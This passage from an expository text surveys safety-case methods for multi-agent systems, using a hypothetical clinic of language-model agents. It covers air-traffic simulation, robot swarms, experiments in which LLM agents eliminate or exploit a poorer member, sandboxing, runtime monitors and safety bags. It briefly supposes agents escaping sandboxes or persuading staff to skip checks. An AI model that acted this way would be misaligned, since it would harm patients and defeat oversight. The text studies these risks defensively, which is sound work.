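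Alexander and Kelly applied the method to two case studies, one hypothetical and one from industry, and found hazards they considered interesting. They still wanted to see it work in a real development project. They argue that the method is worthwhile if it finds even one real hazard that other methods missed, provided engineers do not spend too much time dismissing unrealistic ones.

### Rare accidents in air traffic

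Air traffic researchers have used agent-based simulation both to find possible accidents and to estimate how often they would happen. Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016) review this work in *Emergent Behaviour*. The simulated agents include pilots, controllers and equipment.

One study examined a runway that taxiing aircraft often crossed while others were taking off. An alarm was designed to warn the controller when two aircraft were about to use the runway at once. Fault trees and similar methods had predicted that the alarm would greatly reduce the risk, but simulations showed only a small reduction. In most cases where the alarm gave the controller time to warn a pilot, one of the pilots had already seen the danger and begun to respond. When neither pilot had noticed, the warning often came too late. Even when the alarm worked as designed, its benefit depended on what the pilots were doing.

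Blom and colleagues also report which features a model needs to represent aviation hazards. The most useful was the ability to represent agents that hold different beliefs about the situation without realising it, which was relevant to 41.4 per cent of the hazards. The settings and failures of technical systems were relevant to 19.9 per cent, and basic human errors to 18.0 per cent.

For example, a controller tells a pilot to climb to 31,000 feet, but the pilot hears 32,000 and enters that figure into the aircraft's computer. The computer correctly levels the aircraft off at 32,000 feet, where the controller has placed another aircraft. After the pilot mishears the instruction, everyone acts correctly on what they believe, and nobody notices the error until the aircraft climbs past 31,000 feet.

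Estimating the probability of a collision is harder than finding one, because collisions are so rare. The simplest approach is to run the simulation many times with random variations and divide the number of crashes by the number of runs. But mid-air collisions may happen about once in a billion flight hours, so this could take a lifetime. Instead, researchers can divide the path to a collision into stages. Suppose aircraft come too close in 1 in 1,000 runs, 1 in 1,000 of those cases becomes a near miss, and 1 in 1,000 near misses becomes a collision. The probability of a collision is then

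1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

At each stage, the computer saves the runs that reached the next level of danger and starts many new runs from those points. With 100,000 runs per stage, the researchers would see about 100 dangerous outcomes at each stage and need only 300,000 runs in total. The method gives an unbiased estimate if what happens next depends only on the current state of the simulation. For language-model agents, that state would have to include each agent's entire conversation.

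Blom and Bakker used this kind of simulation to study a design in which pilots, rather than controllers, use onboard equipment to keep aircraft apart. Researchers had argued for years about whether this would be safe in heavy traffic, and simulator trials with real pilots had not settled the question. In the design, aircraft broadcast their planned routes and revise them until no two routes conflict. If a conflict remains, a separate short-term system changes an aircraft's course.

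With three times the traffic of a busy day in 2005, simulated aircraft often passed just outside the permitted minimum distance of 5 nautical miles, but the probability of a closer approach fell steeply between 5.3 and 4.3 miles. Serious losses of separation were much rarer than in British airspace at the time. The steep fall disappeared when the researchers repeated the simulation with the same short-term system but without effective route planning, so the short-term system's success depended on the planning system. The researchers also raised traffic to six times the 2005 level without finding a point at which the system suddenly broke down.

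Blom and colleagues conclude that the results support those who believed in the design. That conclusion is fair for the model, but the comparison with British airspace is between simulated aircraft and real ones.

### What a simulation leaves out

A simulation contains only what its makers put in. If the hospital's engineers forgot that patients sometimes correct their answers, they could run the simulated clinic a million times without seeing a late correction. Alexander and colleagues therefore distinguish whether the analysis has found every hazard in the model from whether the model contains every real hazard. More runs help only with the first. They also warn that a detailed simulation with attractive animation may convince engineers that a system is safe merely because they have seen no accident.

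The objection is much weaker when engineers use simulation only to discover hazards. They can check each simulated accident against the real design and discard it if it could not happen. The simulation's makers also specify the agents' rules without working out all the consequences, so they can still learn something new. The designers of the runway alarm knew that pilots look out of the window, but they needed a simulation to find out how much this reduced the alarm's value.

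A safety case that relies on the absence of accidents in a simulation needs more support. One approach, which Everdij, Blom and Stroeve developed for air traffic, is to estimate how much the differences between model and reality could change the result:

1. List the differences, including wrong parameter values, a wrong structure, missing hazards and changes in how people will operate the system.
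2. Estimate the size of each difference, or the probability that it exists.
3. Measure how strongly the simulated risk responds to each parameter.
4. Calculate how much each wrong parameter value could change the risk.
5. Estimate the effect of the other differences, allowing for the chance that they do not exist.
6. Combine these effects into a corrected estimate with a range of uncertainty.

For example, suppose a 1 per cent increase in the controller's reaction time raises the collision risk by 1.5 per cent. If real controllers take 20 per cent longer to react than simulated ones, the true risk is about 30 per cent higher than the simulated risk. Correcting the estimate this way is much better than declaring the model valid, but it cannot account for a difference that nobody has listed.

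Engineers can reduce their dependence on the model by combining it with other evidence. In their sample safety case for artificial platelets, Alexander and colleagues use theory, simulation, animal tests and clinical trials to support the claim that the platelets would not damage the kidneys. They also recommend comparing the predicted rates of accidents and incidents with the real ones once the system is in use. The hospital could predict how often patients will correct their allergy lists, then compare the prediction with what happens in the clinic's first few months. A poor match would be a reason to distrust the simulation's other results, including those about accidents too rare to observe.

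### A swarm of cloakroom robots

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) places simulation within a complete process for showing that a robot swarm is safe. A swarm is a large group of robots that act on local information, so the swarm's behaviour emerges from their interactions. The six stages of the process are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, specifying the data and tests, designing the behaviour, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence for part of the safety case, and engineers return to earlier stages when they find a problem.

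The example is a cloakroom for events with 50 to 10,000 guests, where robots collect, store and return jackets in small boxes. One hazard is that robots could block an important path. A single stopped robot may be harmless, but many stopped robots can form a wall, so several of the requirements apply to the swarm as a whole:

| Concern | Normal operation | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Robots standing still away from the delivery area | Limit of 10% of the swarm at any time | Limit of 20% |
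| Approaches within 2 metres of a person | Limit of 10 in 1,000 seconds for the whole swarm | Limit of 20 |
| High-impact collisions | Limit of 1 a day | Limit of 2 a day |

If eleven robots each approached one person, the swarm would exceed its limit even though no robot had done anything unusual. Other requirements apply to each robot individually, such as travelling at less than 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest.

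The requirements also specify which faults to test. In one case, a tenth of the robots cannot communicate, and in another, half of the robots have lost half of their wheel motors. The engineers must repeat their simulations for every type of fault, spread them equally across the test environments and include floors that slope by up to 20 degrees. A delivery counts as successful only when all four feet of the box are inside the delivery zone and no robot is touching the box.

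Different requirements call for different methods. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest simulations or physical tests for damaged wheels, because the physics is hard to model formally. They prefer a probabilistic model of the robots' states for finding out how long robots stand still. After these checks, engineers should test the real swarm in a separate storage area where they can shut down all the robots in an emergency.

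A safety expert reviewed the requirements, and the researchers validated all but one of them in a simulation of their laboratory. The exception was the requirement that everyone near the robots carry a device that reveals their location. It may be the hardest requirement to meet at a public event, and a robot without a guest's location cannot slow down in time. The laboratory measured 4 by 4 metres, so the simulation provides little evidence about a crowd of 10,000. The researchers published the process without collision counts or other test figures, and left a full worked example for later.

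### Testing a rule on different models

Engineers who simulate a swarm or an airspace have to model the agents. When the agents are language models, engineers can run the real agents and simulate only the situation. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Yujiao Chen (2026) did this to test the rules under which agents work together. Chen kept the agents, their goals and the task the same, changed one rule, and observed how the group's behaviour changed.

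Chen studied rules about who bears the loss when a group fails. In a real system, the loss might be a smaller computing budget or a shutdown. In the experiment, three agents shared 12 units of resources, sometimes unequally, and had up to three rounds to contribute enough to a common fund. If the fund was still short after the last round, all the remaining agents were eliminated. The rules differed in what happened after an earlier failed round. Chen combined 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 funding targets to create 228 situations. The experiment tested five rules on seven populations, each using a different model, over 33,924 games.

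The table shows the average share of agents eliminated in four of the populations.

| Rule after a failed round | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves before the end | 41% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| A random agent leaves | 16% | 40% | 13% | 21% |
| The agents vote on who leaves | 18% | 76% | 13% | 47% |
| The poorest agent leaves | 48% | 71% | 16% | 46% |
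| The richest agent leaves | 9% | 37% | 29% | 58% |

Changing only the rule altered the elimination rate by 22 to 58 percentage points in every population, but no rule was safest for all of them. Removing the richest agent was safest for Gemini 3 Pro and most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5.

This happens because models respond differently to the incentive a rule creates. When the richest agent is at risk and can afford the whole target, it can save everyone by paying it. Gemini 3 Pro's agents often did so, but GPT-4.1 mini's agents often tried to avoid being the richest, so the fund fell short. When nobody leaves before the end, an agent can wait for the others to pay. This led to failures with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 but almost none with the other five models.

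Removing the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any population in any situation. Suppose three agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and together need 10. If nobody contributes in the first round, the agent with 1 unit is removed. The other two can still reach the target with their 11 units, so they lose nothing by letting the poorest agent go. Under this rule, a poorest agent was eliminated in 30 to 87 per cent of games, depending on the model.

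Chen then tested whether the wording of the rule mattered, using GPT-5.1 in 17 situations. In one-round games, the poorest agent was eliminated 81 per cent of the time when a sentence in the instructions said that the poorest would leave. When Chen removed that sentence but kept the same consequences, the figure fell to 22 per cent. Removing the sentence gave only temporary protection, because the agents could work out the rule from the first elimination. In three-round games, the figure was 65 per cent even without the sentence.

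These games are far simpler than a clinic, and the standard instructions told agents to survive and become the richest. When Chen gave GPT-5.1 agents a cooperative goal instead, the poorest agent was still eliminated in 68 per cent of the three-round games, compared with 87 per cent under the competitive goal. The competitive goal therefore explains only part of the behaviour.

Chen proposes a certification workflow based on the same method. The developer first measures the situation, including how unequal the agents' resources are and how hard the task is, and describes each candidate rule. The developer then runs trials with the exact models that will be used and compares them with a simulated group that cooperates whenever the rule makes this possible, to see whether failures come from the rule or from how the models respond to it. The developer rejects any rule under which the group collapses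 or exploits one member more often than a stated limit allows. The other rules receive provisional approval for that situation and those models, with a list of remaining risks and signs to monitor.

For example, a hospital might want to cut the computing budget of the clinic's slowest agent whenever patients wait too long. Before adopting this rule, it should check whether the other agents start delaying the slowest one to protect their own budgets. It would need many more trials for each combination of situation, rule and model than Chen, who ran at most six games. After six games without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The hospital would also have to repeat the trials after changing a model, a prompt or the rule.

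## Structuring the safety argument for a group

The hospital might now have contracts, proofs, failure estimates, hazard analyses and simulation results. An assessor given only these reports could not tell whether together they show that the clinic is safe. The hospital also has to explain which claim each report supports, and which claims would no longer be justified if the report were wrong.

### Goal Structuring Notation

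Safety engineers often draw this explanation as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The diagram starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) contains the current rules for the notation.

| Element | What it records | Example from the clinic |
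|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The prescriber never orders a drug that conflicts with a completed allergy list |
| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Consider each way in which a conflicting order could arise |
| Solution | Evidence | Results of tests with planted allergies |
| Context | The setting in which a claim applies | Adult outpatients |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true | Patients answer truthfully |
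| Justification | Why a step is reasonable | The tests used the same model version as the clinic |

Arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it. A diamond under a goal marks a claim that nobody has supported yet, so an assessor can quickly see the gaps.

GSN's goals, strategies and solutions correspond to the claims, arguments and evidence in the small tree for the prescriber at the start. GSN also has a separate symbol for context, which matters for a group because evidence about one agent may come from a different setting than evidence about another.

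### One module for each part

Kelly's *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (2001) extended GSN for aircraft in which many functions share a set of computers. Engineers can add a function to such an aircraft, or move one to another computer, but certifiers were used to judging a fixed system. Writing a safety case for every arrangement would cost far too much, and writing one for a single arrangement would lose the flexibility that made the design attractive.

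Kelly's solution was to divide the safety case into modules that match the parts of the system. Each module has an interface that lists the claims it supports, its evidence and context, and any claims for which it needs support from elsewhere. Engineers join two modules in three steps:

1. Match the claims that one module needs with the claims that the other supports.
2. Check that the context and evidence of the two modules are consistent.
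3. Check that every cross-reference leads to something that exists.

They then record the result in a safety case contract. This is an agreement between two arguments, whereas the contracts described earlier bind the agents.

Kelly admits that the second step is easy to state but hard to carry out. Suppose the hospital tested the interviewer on patients aged 18 to 64 and the prescriber on patients aged 60 and over. Even if both sets of tests were excellent, the joined argument would cover only patients aged 60 to 64. A contradiction can also be harder to see, for example if one module treats two components as independent while a diagram in another shows that they share a power supply.

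Even a perfect join would not be enough, because the modules for the parts may not cover what the parts do together. Kelly therefore gives interactions a separate module. One of Kelly's simple examples has a module for the whole system, one for each of two applications and one for the interactions between them. The clinic has three agents, so it would need five modules. The next table applies Kelly's three kinds of change to these five modules.

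| Change | Modules to revise |
|---|---|
| A new prescriber keeps all the old one's promises | Prescriber |
| The prescriber starts sending questions back to the interviewer | Prescriber and interactions, and perhaps the interviewer |
| The hospital gives all the agents a shared memory | Possibly all five |

Kelly also separates intended interactions, such as a message, from unintended ones, such as one program overwriting another's memory. Engineers can often rule out unintended interactions with a single argument that covers every arrangement, for instance by relying on hardware that confines each program to its own memory. They have to revisit the argument about intended interactions whenever the applications change, although they can reuse the part showing that the network delivers messages uncorrupted. A fault can also cause an unintended interaction over an intended connection, as when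 a broken computer floods a shared line with data.

For language-model agents, the reusable part of the safety argument covers less of the danger. The hospital could isolate each agent's memory and argue only once that the isolation holds. But the false summary of the childhood rash would still reach the prescriber in an ordinary message, even if the network worked correctly.

### What modularity saved

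The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies, tried Kelly's approach on the mission computer of a military aircraft. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* that the group wanted to reduce the cost of certifying changed systems. This cost depended on the size of the system rather than the size of the change, and for many changes it approached or exceeded the cost of the first certification.

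The group wrote a modular case for the computer's software alongside the conventional one, so that a failure of the new method would not delay the aircraft. It concluded that the method was feasible but could not report a saving, because its procedure for revising the case after a change was still under development. Kelly was also a co-author, so the people running the trial wanted the method to succeed, which makes the problems they reported more credible.

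The contracts caused several of these problems. Kelly had proposed recording them in tables. In *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues found that a table had no place to explain why one claim supported another, so they replaced the tables with small GSN arguments. A module could then refer to the contract instead of naming a claim in another module, so engineers could replace the supporting module without editing the one that relied on it.

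Checking context remained difficult. In one example from Fenn and colleagues, an application needs the computer to prevent unwanted communication between programs. The top claim in the computer's argument module is that the computer separates programs, but a note lower in the argument limits this to two partitions, p and q. Anyone who read only the top claim would think it covered every program. Fenn and colleagues found it unrealistic to expect contexts written by different teams to match. They asked instead that all the contexts be consistent with one another and that the supporting claim hold everywhere the other module needs it.

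Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, tried a later version of the group's process on a fuel gauge for Scania trucks. Its guidance lacked detailed instructions for working out which parts of the argument a change affects, so they added some. They then considered a planned change to merge the program that estimates the fuel level with the one that warns when it is low. Even this small change affected three of their five modules, so the modules only partly contained its effects. They also consider it impractical to give every component exactly one module, because evidence, standards and the organisation of the work rarely divide along the same lines as the design.

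In *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems*, Bates, Bate and colleagues expect contracts to make software cheaper to change because developers know which constraints to respect. This argument about engineering practice is plausible, but none of these trials compared the cost of a real change with and without modules.

Fenn and colleagues list five conditions under which modules are likely to be worthwhile: the developer can foresee the changes, expects to reuse parts, has a design with clean boundaries, can get suppliers to cooperate, and has a large system. The clinic is small, but its language models will change often, which favours modules. The boundaries are the weak point, because an agent that reads prose can respond to almost anything in it.

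### Where the clinic ends

The hospital's top goal could be that the clinic is acceptably safe for adult outpatients with retrievable medical records while a pharmacist is on duty. The context for this goal has to define "acceptably safe", perhaps as at most one dangerous order per 100,000 patients, with a separate limit on waiting times. It also has to specify what "the clinic" includes.

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, doubts that engineers can apply such methods to highly capable AI systems without first solving deep scientific problems. Long begins with the system boundary. Designers who draw it too small leave out risks they are responsible for, while those who draw it too large have to deal with risks they cannot control.

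A capable agent makes this worse. If the prescriber can write programs, open accounts and give work to other agents online, parts of the clinic may appear after the hospital has drawn the boundary. An agent could also act through people, for example by persuading a nurse to skip a check.

The hospital can answer Long's objection by enforcing a boundary instead of trying to discover one. It can give each agent a short list of permitted actions, run it in a sandbox, and add the claim that no agent can act in any other way. This works well for the clinic, whose agents need only a few tools. It weakens as agents get better at breaking out of sandboxes or manipulating people, because the evidence for the boundary then depends on what the agents can do. The objection therefore limits which agents the hospital can safely use, but the hospital can still make a safety case for a tightly restricted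 clinic.

### A safety argument for the clinic

The strategy for supporting the top goal is to show that each agent does its own job and that the hospital has dealt with the ways the agents could cause harm together. The table lists the claims this requires and the strongest defeater for each, meaning the most serious reason to doubt it. The hospital should record defeaters in the safety case so that it can answer them or openly accept the remaining risk.

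| Claim | Evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent keeps its contract | Tests with the clinic's own models, instructions and hand-overs | The agent behaves differently around other agents from how it behaved in the tests |
| The hospital has identified the hazards of interaction | Analysis of messages and decisions, simulation, independent review | Everyone overlooked the same hazard |
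| Messages mean the same to sender and receiver | Defined fields, and tests that compare what was meant with what was understood | An unusual phrase has a meaning that no field can hold |
| Shared faults are rare enough | A list of everything the agents share, and joint tests of the safeguards | A shared fault is too rare to appear in the tests |
| The clinic fails safely when an agent drops out | Drills in which staff switch off each agent at each step | A faulty agent keeps sending plausible messages |
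| Someone is responsible for the whole clinic | A signed appointment, agreements with suppliers, and records of emergency stops | The responsible person cannot control a supplier's changes |

**Interaction hazards.** No analysis can prove that a list of hazards is complete, but the hospital can estimate how many are missing. Suppose two teams work separately, one finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all the hazards, there are 15/0.6 = 25 in total. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. This estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for everyone to see, as some inputs were for Knight and Leveson's programmers. A large estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a small one is weak evidence that the list is complete.

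**Meaning.** The interviewer could record each allergy as "confirmed", "denied", "unknown" or "not asked", with a written definition of each term. The hospital could then test the interviewer on difficult conversations and ask clinicians what the prescriber should understand from them. It should not rely on agreement between the two agents, because both may misread a phrase in the same way. When a phrase fits none of the fields, the safe response is to pass the patient to a person.

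**Shared faults.** The hospital should list shared models, networks, records, instructions and suppliers, then look for safeguards that have little in common with the agents. The program that searches the transcript for drug names does not use a language model, so it avoids one source of shared faults. But it reads the same transcript as the interviewer, so if speech recognition leaves out "amoxicillin", both will miss it. Joint tests can put an upper limit on the rate of such failures, but they need the large numbers of trials described earlier.

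**Safe failure.** *Cooperative Safety Critical CPS Platooning in SafeCOP*, by Medawar, Scholle and Šljivo, offers a useful model in its design for truck platoons. The design gives the cooperative function its own module in the safety case and adds a runtime manager that checks the trucks' contracts while they drive. A truck may follow at 5 metres while messages from the others arrive reliably. If between three and six messages a second are late or missing, it must keep at least 10 metres away. If more than six are, it relies on its own sensors and keeps 20 metres away. If those sensors also become unreliable, it switches to simple cruise control and keeps 30 metres away.

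These published contracts cover failures that happen one after another, but not a truck that loses its messages and its own sensors at the same moment, before it has switched modes. That truck would need one of the project's general fallbacks, such as stopping every truck. A shared fault could cause this combination, so the clinic's drills should also include switching off several agents at once.

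The clinic could have similar steps. If the diagnostician is late, a doctor takes over the diagnosis. If the allergy list is unavailable, the prescriber cannot order anything. But neither step helps when a faulty agent keeps responding. To find such failures, the hospital could send a fictional patient with a known allergy through the clinic every hour and block the resulting order before it reaches the pharmacy. This would reveal a complete failure within about an hour. If the prescriber missed only 1 allergy in 100, the hourly test would take about four days on average to reveal the fault.

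**Responsibility.** In the avionics group's scheme, each supplier argues only for what its component guarantees, and the main contractor argues for the aircraft. The hospital would have to take the contractor's role and name a person with the authority and means to stop the clinic. The law may not help this person much. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds important gaps in legal liability for AI agents, especially concerning model developers. The hospital could require suppliers to announce every change in advance and reject any supplier that would not agree.

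The claim is much harder to support when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), commissioned by the Australian government, presents a framework for this situation. If a pharmacy chain owns the prescriber, the hospital's named person may be able to disconnect it but not to inspect or correct it. The safety case should then claim only that the hospital can safely stop using the prescriber.

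### York's guidance for autonomous systems

The hospital does not have to invent the rest of the structure. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, provide GSN patterns, which are reusable arguments with blanks to fill in, and a process for producing the evidence. The process has eight stages:

1. Define the operating context.
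2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Define a safe operating concept, a specification of how the system must behave to keep those scenarios under control.
4. Derive safety requirements.
5. Justify the design.
6. Manage hazardous failures.
7. Deal with operation outside the intended context.
8. Verify the system.

The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The pattern divides this claim into safety within the operating context and safety outside it. For the clinic, the second part would cover a child who registers as an adult, or a pharmacist who leaves early. The hospital would have to show that the clinic recognises such a situation and hands the patient over safely. Black squares in the diagrams mark where the developer must also justify confidence in something the argument uses, such as the list of hazards.

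SACE is written for an individual autonomous system. It covers that system's interactions with other agents, including other autonomous systems, but explicitly excludes the additional problems that arise when several systems collaborate. It also assumes that the developer already has a conventional safety process that looks for common-cause failures, and that someone else has decided what "sufficiently safe" means. Its activities end before the system goes into use.

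There are still two ways to apply SACE. The hospital could treat the whole clinic as one autonomous system and the agents as its components. SACE passes safety requirements down through successive levels of the design, so the hospital could derive each agent's contract from the goal for the clinic. This suits a closed clinic, but the hospital would have to add the claims about meaning and shared faults itself. Alternatively, each supplier could treat its own agent as the system and the others as part of the environment. This would work even if the suppliers never met, but it would produce three separate safety cases and no safety argument for the clinic as a whole.

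### Safety cases for frontier and agentic AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have adopted the term "safety case" more recently. *Safety Cases* (2024), an influential early framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, includes groups. It divides a deployment into subsystems, such as an agent together with a classifier that monitors its outputs. The developer first argues that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone, then looks for ways interactions between subsystems could cause one and argues that these are also unlikely.

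This is close to Kelly's division into modules for the parts and a module for interactions, and it suits the clinic well. But it gives both tasks to the developer, who must know all the subsystems, and in an open group nobody knows them all. The argument also has to put a number on "unlikely", and for interactions that number depends on how often the subsystems fail together.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that such work uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They object that it concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model. Engineers make an aircraft safe by reducing its dangers throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence that it is safe. An AI developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has a much weaker argument. For the clinic, this means the hospital should have drawn up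 its table of messages before choosing the agents, while it could still replace prose with fixed fields.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise proposals for separate safety cases for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because the stages affect one another. The same criticism applies to giving each agent a separate module. Kelly's interaction module addresses this, provided that someone writes it as carefully as the other modules. Feakins and colleagues' worked example concerns frontier models that might help make weapons of mass destruction or deceive their developers, so it offers little direct help with interaction between agents.

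*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers more practical help with writing the document. It classifies claims, arguments and evidence, and provides templates that developers can combine. One of its patterns is for systems whose right answers nobody knows for certain. The hospital could use it to argue that the agents make no more dangerous orders than the clinic they replace, although it would first have to find out how many the clinic made. Another pattern is for systems that keep changing, which matters because a supplier may update its language model without telling the hospital.

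Lee and colleagues include agentic AI in their scope, but their four patterns deal with discovering capabilities, judging risk without known answers, managing updates and setting thresholds. The hospital could fill in a template for each agent, but it would have to write its own argument about how the agents interact.

The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) comes closer to the missing subject, because its companion report on managing the risks of agents includes multi-agent stability among its ten principles. Others, such as traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility, correspond to evidence that the clinic needs for its claims about responsibility and safe failure. The hospital can use the principles as a checklist, but they do not show how the pieces of evidence together support the top goal.

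### The risk of confirmation bias

Someone asked to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it is not. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for this kind of effect on people's thinking, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety", where a document is used merely to approve a decision already made.

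Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes a safety case done badly. If engineers start the case when they start the design, they can collect evidence about risks while there is still time to reduce them. Clymer replies in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* that he expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking, because a researcher who writes out the whole argument may notice gaps that ordinary testing would not expose. His example is a problem too rare to appear in any evaluation but common enough to occur in use.

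Both replies describe what a careful author would do, but authors would still have an incentive to be less careful. The hospital could weaken that incentive by paying a separate team to find defeaters and by setting the acceptance limits before it sees the results. If it promised in advance to reject the clinic after more than one missed allergy in 3,000 planted cases, a second miss would be harder to explain away.

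### Arguments that people can read

A precise argument may also fail because the people who must approve it cannot follow it. Krause, Hesketh and Robertson (1997), in *Reliable and accountable system design*, ask how engineers can be precise without alienating clients who do not know formal languages. Few specialists in other fields, such as senior doctors, would accept a specification they could not read, and any who signed a page of temporal logic would not really have checked it.

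Krause and colleagues describe one remedy, a program called Attempto that translates a restricted form of English into logic. In a specification for a cash machine, a customer enters a card and a personal code, and the next sentence begins "If it is not valid", where "it" could mean the card or the code. Attempto interprets "it" as the code, reprints the sentence with that interpretation marked, and leaves the user to reword the sentence if the interpretation is wrong. The hospital's rules could contain the same ambiguity: "The prescriber reads the diagnosis and the allergy list. If it is incomplete, the prescriber waits."

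Attempto used a limited vocabulary for each field, and in 1997 nobody had published an account of using it on a large application. A language model could now paraphrase much freer English, but its paraphrase might hide a mistake in the formula. A fixed translation is clumsier, but it always produces the same formula from the same sentence.

Length is another obstacle because a real safety case may run to hundreds of pages. GSN diagrams can also become too crowded to follow, as the avionics group found when it added modules. To address this, the group placed each module inside one larger module and allowed references only between modules at the same level. With this structure, a reader of the clinic's case could judge the top goal and its six supporting claims first, and open the argument about the prescriber only when necessary.

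Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who have spent years developing safety cases at York, found very little research on whether the safety case method as a whole makes systems safer. The hospital could at least test its own reviewers by giving them a copy of the safety case with a few planted flaws, such as test results from an old version of the prescriber or a missing claim about shared faults, and counting how many they find. If they missed most of the flaws, their approval of the real case would be weak evidence that it is sound.

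## Certifying a group that keeps changing

Even if a reviewer finds every flaw in the safety case, the approval covers the clinic only as it is that day. A week later a supplier may update the interviewer's language model, and within a month the hospital may replace the diagnostician or add a fourth agent. Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that certifiers usually assume engineers can identify a finite set of hazards beforehand, and that this set stays the same for the life of the system. That assumption may fail each time an agent changes.

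Repeating the whole certification after every change would be slow and expensive, so engineers have looked for ways to do part of the checking while the system runs.

### The Elektra safety bag

A railway interlocking sets the points and signals at a station so that no two trains receive conflicting routes. In 1985, Alcatel Austria began developing an electronic interlocking called Elektra. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) explains that the company met the strict safety requirements by giving Elektra two channels with different designs.

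The control channel is ordinary software that takes a signaller's request and works out which points to move and which signals to clear. The other channel is an expert system called the safety bag. Before a command reaches the track, the safety bag checks it against rules about what must never happen, such as a signal clearing while another train occupies the route. The command takes effect only if both channels accept it.

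This design was much easier to certify than a single large program. The safety bag only had to recognise a dangerous route, not find a good one, so its rules could be few and simple. An early prototype had about 100 to 200 rules, which a railway expert could read and compare with the operating rules. The certifier did not have to show that the control software was free of errors, because a dangerous command also had to get past the safety bag. If the safety bag wrongly refused a command, the signal stayed red and the train waited.

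The same design lets engineers rewrite the control channel without redoing the argument about the rules, as long as the new version sends commands in the same form. The clinic's program for blocking unconfirmed drug orders is also a safety bag, but it is conventional software that checks AI. Elektra used an expert system to check conventional software.

A safety bag can't detect a danger that its rules omit. It also fails if both channels rely on the same false information, such as a sensor that reports an empty track when a train is standing on it. It can veto a command but can't make the control channel do anything useful. This last limitation matters more in a hospital than on a railway, because a patient with a serious infection is not safe while waiting for treatment.

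### Monitors built from the safety analysis

Engineers learn a great deal about how a system can fail, but mostly stop using that knowledge once the system is certified. *Distributed On-line Safety Monitor Based on Safety Assessment Model and Multi-agent System* (Dheedan, 2012), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hull, proposed loading it into a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the system during operation and warns or intervenes when something goes wrong.

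Earlier monitors of this kind were single central programs, which are poorly suited to a large distributed system. Dheedan instead used a team of agents, one for each subsystem and others above them for larger parts of the system. Each agent compares sensor readings with the values it expects. If they differ, it looks for the cause in a model derived from the original safety analysis, such as a fault tree. The agents then raise an alarm and apply a corrective measure.

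Dheedan tested the monitor on an aircraft fuel system by interrupting the flow to one engine, introducing a leak and making a sensor fail. A second case study covered an aircraft's brakes. The monitor also suppressed false and unimportant alarms, because one fault can set off dozens of alarms that hide its cause.

Suppressing false alarms can delay the detection of real faults. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading 1 per cent of the time. If the monitor waits for three abnormal readings in a row, it needs three readings to detect a real fault, but the chance of a false alarm falls to one in a million if the errors are independent. They are not independent when a sensor sticks, because it repeats the same wrong reading.

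The hospital could turn its table of message faults into a monitor in the same way. For the entry about late corrections, the monitor would hold a patient's drug orders whenever the interviewer had sent a correction that the prescriber had not acknowledged. The monitor would keep working if the language model changed, because it depends only on the messages.

Such a monitor detects only the faults in its model, so a hazard that the analysts missed before certification will probably go undetected afterwards. For example, it would not flag a summary that was fluent and on time but left out an allergy. Dheedan's monitor is itself a group of cooperating agents, so the safety case also has to cover lost messages and shared faults among the monitors.

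### Certificates with conditions

A monitor can warn the prescriber that the interviewer has a problem, but the prescriber also needs a way to determine what it may still do. The safety researchers Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp proposed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for this purpose. Engineers assess each component in advance and give it several guarantees, each with conditions about the component's surroundings and what other components guarantee. When the components connect, they exchange guarantees and determine which conditions hold.

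Suppose the clinic may issue at most one dangerous order per 100,000 patients, and a missed allergy leads to a dangerous order one time in 20. The certificates might contain these conditions:

| What the interviewer guarantees | Condition | What the prescriber may do |
|---|---|---|
| It misses an allergy for at most 1 patient in 10,000 | It can read the patient's medical record | Order drugs without further checks |
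| It misses an allergy for at most 1 patient in 500 | It can question the patient but not read the record | Order drugs after a pharmacist has questioned the patient again |
| Nothing | | Order nothing |

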